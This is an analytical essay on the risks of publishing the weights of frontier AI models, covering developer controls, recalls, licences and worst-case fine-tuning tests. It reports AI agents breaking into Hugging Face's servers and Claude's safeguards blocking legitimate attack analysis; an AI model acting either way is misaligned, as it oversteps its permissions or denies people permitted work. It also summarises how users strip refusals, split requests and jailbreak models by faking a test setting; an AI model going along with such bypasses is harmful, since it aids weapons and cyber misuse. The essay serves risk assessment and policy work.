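# Risks of releasing the weights of highly capable AI models

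## What open weights are and what a release decision has to settle

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training sets. A language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts a question into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into words. Almost all of the model's abilities are stored in its weights. Weights are also called parameters, and developers describe a model's size by how many it has. A small model has a few billion, and the largest that anyone can download has 2.8 trillion.

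Some AI companies publish the weights of their best models and others never do. The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Weights that help a hospital or a small firm will work just as well for someone planning an attack, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

A hosted, or "closed", model stays on its developer's servers. People use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers, but they never hold the weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advice from the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a scale of access. At one end, nobody outside the developer can use the model.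 Next come models that people can use only through one application, then models open to other software through an API, then models that customers can also retrain through the API without receiving the weights, as OpenAI allowed with GPT-5. Models with downloadable weights follow. At the far end, the developer publishes the weights, training data and code, with no limits on use.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service from 23 October 2026, then put the weights up for download on 4 November. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to the Vietnamese business site CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), and running it takes a server with around eight specialised Nvidia graphics processors. Few individuals own such a machine, but they can rent one or pay one of the many cloud companies that run the model for customers. Many small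 open-weight models run on a good desktop computer.

Where a model runs decides which protections its developer can apply. Some protections are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Others are outside the weights. Filters, for example, are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, screens requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can close the accounts behind them, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). It can do this because every request passes through its servers. A developer can also package filters with downloadable weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that users can trivially switch them off.

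A model's trained refusals are released along with its weights, but fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can remove them. Firms use the same procedure to adapt a general model to legal drafting, medical notes, or a language the original developer neglected. Some developers have tried to make weights resist the removal of refusals, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that users could undo the defences then available in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

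"Open source" is a looser term that people often use for all of these models. In ordinary software it means that anyone may read the source code, change it and pass it on under a licence with few conditions. Most published AI models fall short of that because their developers release the weights but keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it. Many licences also carry restrictions; Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama models as an example. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both open-weight and open source, but K3.1 Pro doesn't fully fit the stricter definition, since very large commercial operators need a separate agreement with Moonshot to use it. For judging risk, the weights matter far more than the licence, because a licence restrains only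 people who care about breaking it.

### The open-weight models of late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. The best-known families are Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM (from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu) and Qwen (from Alibaba). The table gives a selection from Artificial Analysis' comparison page for open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, as of November 2026. The score is the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of professional, scientific and programming work.

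| Model | Developer | Score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 46 | 2.8 trillion |
| Hy4 | Tencent (China) | 35 | 774 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 33 | 552 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 32 | 753 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 31 | 594 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | 30 | 1 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 26 | 1.1 trillion |
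| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | 20 | 27 billion |

According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the top hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored far higher on the same index, at 65 in late November.

Qwen ranks low in the table because Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without publishing the weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, describes this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, although Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, was also available only through an API. On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model designed for people to run on their own machines, as TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported. Developers decide model by model, so a company's past openness is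 a poor guide to its next release.

Nearly every argument about release is affected by how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. The lag is the number of months an open-weight model takes to match the capability of a hosted model. In the most careful estimate, published in May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

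The four-month estimate depends on how Epoch defined "not significantly better." Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated its index many times on randomly resampled scores and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. That is a lenient test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be the higher one, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Four months therefore looks like the low end of what Epoch's data support.

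Epoch gives two more reasons to think its figure is too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot tune their models to, and developers of hosted models do not always release their strongest ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum analysis, compared private and public benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also raises the possibility that the gap looks bigger than it is, because some testers run open-weight models through outside providers, which may degrade them.

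Later estimates vary around Epoch's. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measured the lag on the day each open-weight model came out and got roughly two to six months, according to a second-hand account in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). By his method, Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the hosted model it matched. This measures the lag at its shortest, because the lag grows until a better open-weight model comes out. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model, and its lag behind Fable 5.1 had grown to 93 days. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap could widen to nine months if US controls on chip exports and tighter defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) slow Chinese developers down. The article offers little support for this forecast beyond recent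 index scores.

Four months remains a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models lag the best hosted models in general capability, though the real lag is probably longer. It can also be longer in particular fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyberattack skills. On any of these estimates, people can now download a model that does most of what the best hosted model could do a year ago.

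### What defenders of open weights claim for them

The clearest benefit of open weights is privacy. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient or client records to anyone else. Open models can also be cheaper, because anyone with the hardware may offer them and competition lowers prices. Who can run a model privately depends heavily on its size. A small office can run a model with 27 billion parameters, but one that needs eight data-centre processors is practical only for well-funded organisations. The argument over dangerous capabilities is mostly about these larger models.

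Researchers value open weights because they can examine a model's internal calculations, alter them and see what happens, whereas outsiders using a hosted model can only send questions and read the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, which also recognises the risks, describes open-weight systems as the "lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". Defenders of open weights also argue that more people studying a model will find more of its faults, and compare this with Linux, the open-source operating system, whose large community of programmers finds and repairs its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues accept that wider study makes the discovery of flaws more likely, but they do not treat it as certain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thinks they are at least as likely to make it harder.

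Another argument for open weights is competition. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without published weights a few companies would decide who may use the technology and on what terms. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to the *Media Monitor* summary. *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents open-weight models as a way to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and less developed nations. It cites figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to which Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year. Xinhua has an interest in making this case, but Bengio and colleagues, who do not, also warn that communities with few resources risk exclusion from AI's benefits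 without open weights.

Defenders of open weights also value having a model that no provider can alter. A company can update, restrict or withdraw a hosted model at any time, and a business or scientific experiment that relied on the old version has no recourse. A downloaded copy does not change, and a provider's filters cannot block legitimate work on it. In July 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

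None of this is in serious dispute for models too weak to do much damage. Bengio and colleagues say the benefits of releasing such models may well outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The decision is harder when a model could help someone do serious harm.

### Marginal risk

Would-be attackers already have search engines, textbooks, hosted models and older open-weight models, so a release should be judged by what it adds to them. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. An open-weight model released in December 2026 that only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro would have a small marginal risk, because anyone can already download a model with that capability. Publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 would have a larger marginal risk.

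The concept of marginal risk has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the choice of comparison. A hosted model of equal ability is a poor baseline if its filters stop the requests an attacker would make, so a defender of release who uses that baseline is assuming that the filters fail. Second, small increases add up. If each new open-weight model raises some risk by 5 percent over the previous one, and each developer judges its own 5 percent increase acceptable, the risk is about 63 percent higher after ten releases, even though no one decided to accept that total. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning without this calculation. To account for the accumulation, an assessor has to compare each release with a fixed starting point as well as with the best open-weight model already available.

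### The questions in order

Someone judging a proposed release has to settle the following questions, roughly in this order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For instance, a model that stays harmless even after someone retrains it to cause harm needs much less scrutiny on the remaining questions.

1. What can the developer no longer do once the weights are public?
2. How dangerous could a capable and hostile user make the model, and can the developer find that out before release?
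3. Who would gain something from the weights that they could not get through hosted access or by theft?
4. How much would the model add to the danger of biological or chemical weapons, and of cyberattack?
5. Do defenders gain as much from the same weights as attackers do, and do they gain it in time?
6. Could hidden misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims or break rules in ways the developer did not intend) spread in copies that nobody can correct, or could autonomous agents run on copies that no developer can stop?
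7. What would the release do to export controls, to AI law and to the race between developers?
8. At what level of capability, given all of this, should developers stop publishing weights?

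## What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that hosts its own model can log requests, automatically detect suspicious ones, ban accounts, report users to the authorities, update its filters, patch the model and withdraw it. Publishing the weights permanently ends nearly all of these controls, so how much the developer gives up depends partly on how well those controls work.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its controls work. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several in which users got past its controls.

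### Logging and automated detection

Every request to a hosted model comes with an account and a network address, and the developer can keep the text for a time and search it later. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for military as well as peaceful use. Even hosted models have gaps in logging, because some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not store what they send.

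Automated filters called classifiers, like those Anthropic uses, score each exchange as it arrives and can block it or pass it to human investigators. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to find mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. When Anthropic's investigators looked into where the request had come from, they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

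A developer can't log or screen what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines. This privacy attracts hospitals and law firms, but it also protects attackers. A cloud company that runs the model for customers could still log and screen their use, but a customer who objects can switch to another company or rent a bare server. So the first evidence of misuse tends to come from the victims' side. In August 2026, for example, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

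### Account bans and reports to authorities

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had identified as breaking its rules on cyber misuse. In September 2026 it also disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. One was the chikungunya project, and others involved avian influenza and toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

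In another case, a single subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the platform, because it runs entirely on local machines with local models. Similarly, a Yemen-based group that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets lost its accounts, but it had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

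Reporting misuse also depends on being able to see how a model is used. After the chikungunya investigation, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and with the other AI companies whose models the platform had used. It also shared findings with governments after banning an Iran-linked user who had compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces. Governments and United Nations panels have usually uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas a company that hosts a model can sometimes see the work while it is still being planned.

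When people run a downloaded model themselves, its developer can't ban them or report their conversations. The developer could still report a modified version that someone advertises publicly, but it would have no better way of finding the advertisement than anyone else.

### Filter updates and patches

A developer that hosts its model can use each case of misuse to improve its filters. Anthropic updated its classifiers after analysing the 832 banned accounts, and it launched new ones for high-yield explosives and weapons development after its investigations in 2026. The filters run on its servers, so an update applies to every user automatically. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a better filter, but only people who want a filter will install it.

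A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer patch the copies people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. If users had found the same flaw in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file but could not have changed the copies people already had. The download figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly, but even a small fraction of it is too many copies to trace.

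An open-weight developer also has less reason to fix flaws quickly. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce recipes for chemical weapons by persuading it that it was in a safe test environment. Mindgard told Moonshot, but had received no reply when CBS News reported the test in October. A quick fix would have protected only users of Moonshot's own service and people who chose to replace their copies.

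### Withdrawal and failed recalls

As a last resort, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, sometimes within hours. Nolan reports in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that a US Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on a Friday evening in June 2026. The article appeared on a little-known site, so the details need confirming. By Nolan's account, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next morning in Beijing and promised to publish its weights the following week. Once the weights were public, no such order could have disabled the model.

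Some developers present the inability to revoke access as an advantage. When the French company Mistral released the final version of its Le Chonk model in October 2026, it stressed that nobody could centrally cut off access to open weights, according to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*. This benefits European governments worried about depending on American suppliers, but it also means that nobody can centrally cut off a user who misuses the model.

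In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had launched its own hosted version almost as Microsoft withdrew the original. It kept the model available and published its own toxicity results. On 23 May someone published *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024), a version of the smallest model in the family with its refusals removed, and a hosting service still offered it in June 2026.

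This was an easy case for a recall. Microsoft acted within hours, and the problem was a skipped test that its researchers planned to complete before publishing the model again, so few people had a strong reason to save a copy. Attackers would have a much stronger reason to save a model that a developer withdrew because it was unusually good at helping them.

Microsoft's Mage-Flow image models may be a more recent example. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a post on an anonymous website, reports that Microsoft took them down in July 2026 while converted copies stayed available through other people's uploads. I have seen neither confirmation nor an explanation for the removal, so WizardLM-2 remains the better evidence.

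Recalls fail because people quickly copy and modify popular models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. By 6 September, the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads, and other users had published 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. A quantised version stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. All of these versions are separate files, so deleting the original does not remove them. Anyone could download the model without approval, so Z.ai had no list of people to contact.

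Mirrors also make it harder to withdraw published weights. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as torrents, files that users share directly between their own computers. The site advertises that nobody can ever take them down. This is an exaggeration, since a torrent disappears when the last person stops sharing it, but a developer cannot end one by writing to a single company.

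Public platforms retain some control over released models. In 2026, Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*), but in July it still hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop hosting it, which matters most for the largest models. A recall can therefore cut off casual users, but anyone who kept a copy and has the hardware can still run the model, even on machines with no internet connection.

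### What licences can and cannot do

Developers can attach conditions to published weights. GLM-5.3's licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, so anyone may use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian analysis of the release, Z.ai added one unusual condition. It applies to companies that sell access to the model in a way that gives customers meaningful control over its inputs or training data, and that earn more than $10 billion, including affiliates' earnings, in any twelve months. These companies must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review involves.

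This kind of clause can work because large cloud companies have lawyers, public reputations and assets that a court can reach. They also see their customers' requests, so a review could in principle make them do some of the monitoring that the developer has given up. But the condition exempts smaller hosting companies and anyone who runs the model privately. It also does not apply to the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.ai released under the plain MIT licence. On 2 September noze counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model.

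No licence lets a developer recall every copy of a published model, and a permissive one makes recall harder. The MIT licence, for example, allows redistribution, so a developer who uses it has already permitted others to host mirrors. A stricter licence would give the developer grounds to demand that a public site delete its copy, but the developer could not enforce it against private users it didn't know about.

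### How leaky the hosted controls are

Defenders of open weights can fairly argue that determined users already get around hosted controls, so a developer loses less by publishing weights than it seems. Anthropic's own cases support this argument well.

After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator regained access within days. The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this, and the chikungunya research continued. A reseller with more than a dozen customers gave one of them access to Opus 5, which took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on venoms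 and toxins also went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons.

Users can also get around many controls by splitting up the work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user broke the project into small, harmless-looking pieces.

It is hard to say how much these leaks matter overall because Anthropic can describe only the misuse it found. The 832 bans might represent most of the serious cyber misuse on its service or a small part of it.

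Even so, leaky controls kept the researcher in the avian influenza case from using Anthropic's stronger models for the work. The researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude about adapting the virus to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on two of Anthropic's weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but it is plausible given how old and weak those models were. If Anthropic had published the weights of a stronger model, the researcher could have run that model without the classifiers.

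Anyone evading the controls on a hosted service also has to keep doing so. The chikungunya operator had to find new identities, resellers and relays, and each attempt gave Anthropic another chance to notice. A well-organised team with state support can keep this up. Someone working alone may not manage it for long, but would need to download an open model only once.

In response to its leaks, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for users whose identity and institution it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer that publishes weights can no longer limit access to approved users, and it also loses the controls it already uses.

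I think the leaks substantially reduce the loss for skilled and well-funded users, but much less for everyone else. They don't weaken the argument about patches and withdrawal, because a user who evades a ban still loses the model when its developer switches it off.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Because a developer cannot undo publication, it can be worth waiting even when the chance of a problem is small. Suppose a developer can publish today or spend a few more weeks testing. Let b be the benefit that society forgoes in each week of waiting, and t the number of weeks. Let p be the chance that the wait reveals a flaw serious enough to stop the release, and H the harm that stopping it avoids. Waiting costs b × t and is worth p × H on average, so it pays when

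p × H > b × t

If one week's benefit is the unit, b = 1. With a two-week delay and a 1 percent chance of finding a decisive flaw, H must exceed 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200, so the harm would have to outweigh almost four years of the model's benefits. H would need to exceed only 40 if the chance were 5 percent, but 2,000 if it were 0.1 percent. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real release.

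p depends on whether a serious flaw exists, whether the tests would find it, and whether the developer would then cancel the release. If there is a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw and the tests would catch one in five such flaws, p is 1 percent, assuming the developer would cancel. If the developer intends to publish whatever the tests show, p is zero and the wait is useless as a safeguard.

By the same formula, hosted models need less delay. Suppose a flaw causes 10 units of harm a week, and a two-week delay has a 1 percent chance of catching it but a downside of 2 units. On a hosted model, the developer notices the flaw and fixes it after two weeks, so catching it before release avoids only 20 units of harm. The delay is then worth 0.2 units, and the developer should release the model now. If the weights are public and copies stay in use for 100 weeks, catching the flaw avoids 1,000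 units, so the delay is worth 10 units and the developer should wait.

Even a very large H does not justify waiting forever, because testing finds less as time goes on. Another week of testing is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a decisive flaw that week, multiplied by H, exceeds b. When H is 1,000 times b, testers should stop once that chance falls below 0.1 percent.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was highly capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to test and strengthen its safety controls during that time, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that once it released the weights, it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model.

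The delay probably sacrificed little. Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service in the meantime, and they could already download Kimi K3, an open-weight model with about the same overall score. The delay withheld only the benefits that GLM-5.3's weights offered beyond those alternatives. There was also reason to think that p was not negligible, because Z.ai wrote on GLM-5.3's page that the model's "cyber capability developed faster than we expected", and a developer that has just been surprised by its model has good grounds to expect another surprise.

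It is less clear whether the wait worked as a safeguard. According to noze, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. The model's page gives benchmark scores and test settings but no findings from the security partners. Without those findings, or a statement of what result would have stopped the release, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay could have changed anything. The delay may still have given defenders a short head start, which the formula leaves out.

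Two weeks is also too short to find flaws that show up only in ordinary use. To find these, Casper and colleagues suggest staged deployment, in which a developer first offers the model as a hosted service and publishes the weights later. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the model. Moonshot did this briefly with Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing the weights 12 days after the hosted launch. A longer hosted period is a minor inconvenience for users who can already reach the model, but a greater one for those who cannot send their data to the developer.

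## How to test the worst that users could make of a model

Delaying publication to run more tests helps a developer little if the tests measure the model only as shipped, with its refusals in place and no further training. Most safety tests measure only that, but people who download the weights can remove the refusals and train the model further.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, it scored above 20 percent, the approximate level of human experts. Testing only the release version would have suggested that the model could not help an attacker.

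Worst-case testing means trying to make a model as dangerous as a capable, hostile user could, and measuring how dangerous it becomes. Such a user can remove the model's refusals, connect it to a web browser or other software, run it many times and keep the best answer, and train it on specialist material. The tester has to try all of this before release, while the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

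Refusals are so easy to remove that a tester should assume they are gone. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its scores on general benchmarks. Most users do not have to do this themselves. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that by late November 2025 Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models altered specifically to lack safeguards. The figure comes from a search for two common labels, so it probably includes many versions of the same models.

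Refusals also make a model's abilities harder to measure. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Those refusals are a protection in a hosted model, but in an open-weight model they would only have hidden its abilities from the tester.

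### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the fullest public example of worst-case testing. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know whether hostile training could bring it to "High" capability and whether the release would advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI's internal rules define "High" capability as a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

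The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a budget of millions of dollars for computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker by using OpenAI's most effective training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They tested the model on biology and cybersecurity, but left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to High in that area.

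For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and internal biology data. They added exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, where early versions were furthest behind human experts. They then compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what a user might get from a hosted model by evading its controls.

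| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions on creating a threat | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
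| Four outside tests with SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

The outside tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, were less reassuring than OpenAI's own. In them, gpt-oss matched o3, whereas the paper's summary places it below o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be under the High threshold, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology that July.

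For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on harder, professional-level challenges and on five simulated computer networks. The training raised its score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and o3 still did better. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

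Other ways of improving the model's hacking added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The extra training improved hacking ability so little because the model's failures were mostly general. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. It had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time.

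OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

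The study has several limits, most of which it acknowledges. The training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the tools were basic. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker would have to complete. The researchers also did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was, which is a safer error than understating the advance. OpenAI was judging its own product, though SecureBio's involvement helps.

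### What has changed since the gpt-oss study

The comparison models are now out of date. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer open-weight model. Kimi scored higher on the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench (50.5 percent to 42.2) but lower on another, Cybench (40.0 percent to 49.5). The gap between open-weight and hosted models also narrowed in 2026. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

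In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. A year later, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A developer who repeated OpenAI's method today would compare its model with much stronger open-weight models, so it might find a small marginal risk even if its own model could do serious damage. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

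### Capability gained after release

A worst-case test can also go out of date because people find better ways to train the same model. Pre-training, in which a language model learns most of what it knows from enormous amounts of text, produces the base model. All later training, including teaching the model to hold a conversation, write code or use tools, is called post-training.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out about two months earlier. According to Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3, all the improvement came from post-training. The score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can develop attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.2 completed 39 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a similar benchmark, and GLM-5.3 completed 130. The gain was much smaller, from 77.2 to 84.5 percent, on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws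 rather than exploiting them.

If a developer in June 2026 had decided not to publish any model that could score 50 percent on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 as shipped would have passed, scoring more than 25 points below that limit. Two months of further work on the same base would have raised the score to at least 50 percent. The developer could have retested the model in August, but by then other people would have had the weights.

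Z.ai ran these tests itself, and it is a specialist laboratory that knows its own model well, so its results are not a fair guide to what an ordinary attacker could do. How worrying the increase is depends partly on whether Z.ai intended it. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" on the model's page, but Axios reported that the company trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. A hostile team would have to do similar work if deliberate training explains most of the gain, but if ordinary training in coding explains it, people with no bad intentions could accidentally make a published model more dangerous.

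This increase seems to conflict with the result for gpt-oss, which barely improved at hacking after extra training. One likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 also became better at long tasks in general. Its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3 percent. Similar general weaknesses held gpt-oss back, so a test that adds only hacking exercises to a model's training may miss the improvement that matters most.

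No one can predict how much post-training will add to a model's capabilities over the following year, but a developer can leave a margin between its worst-case test result and the level it considers unacceptable. The example of GLM-5.3 suggests that this margin should be wide.

### Filtering the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Filtering that knowledge out of the pre-training data is a more promising approach. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for biology, then tried to undo the effect with hostile fine-tuning.

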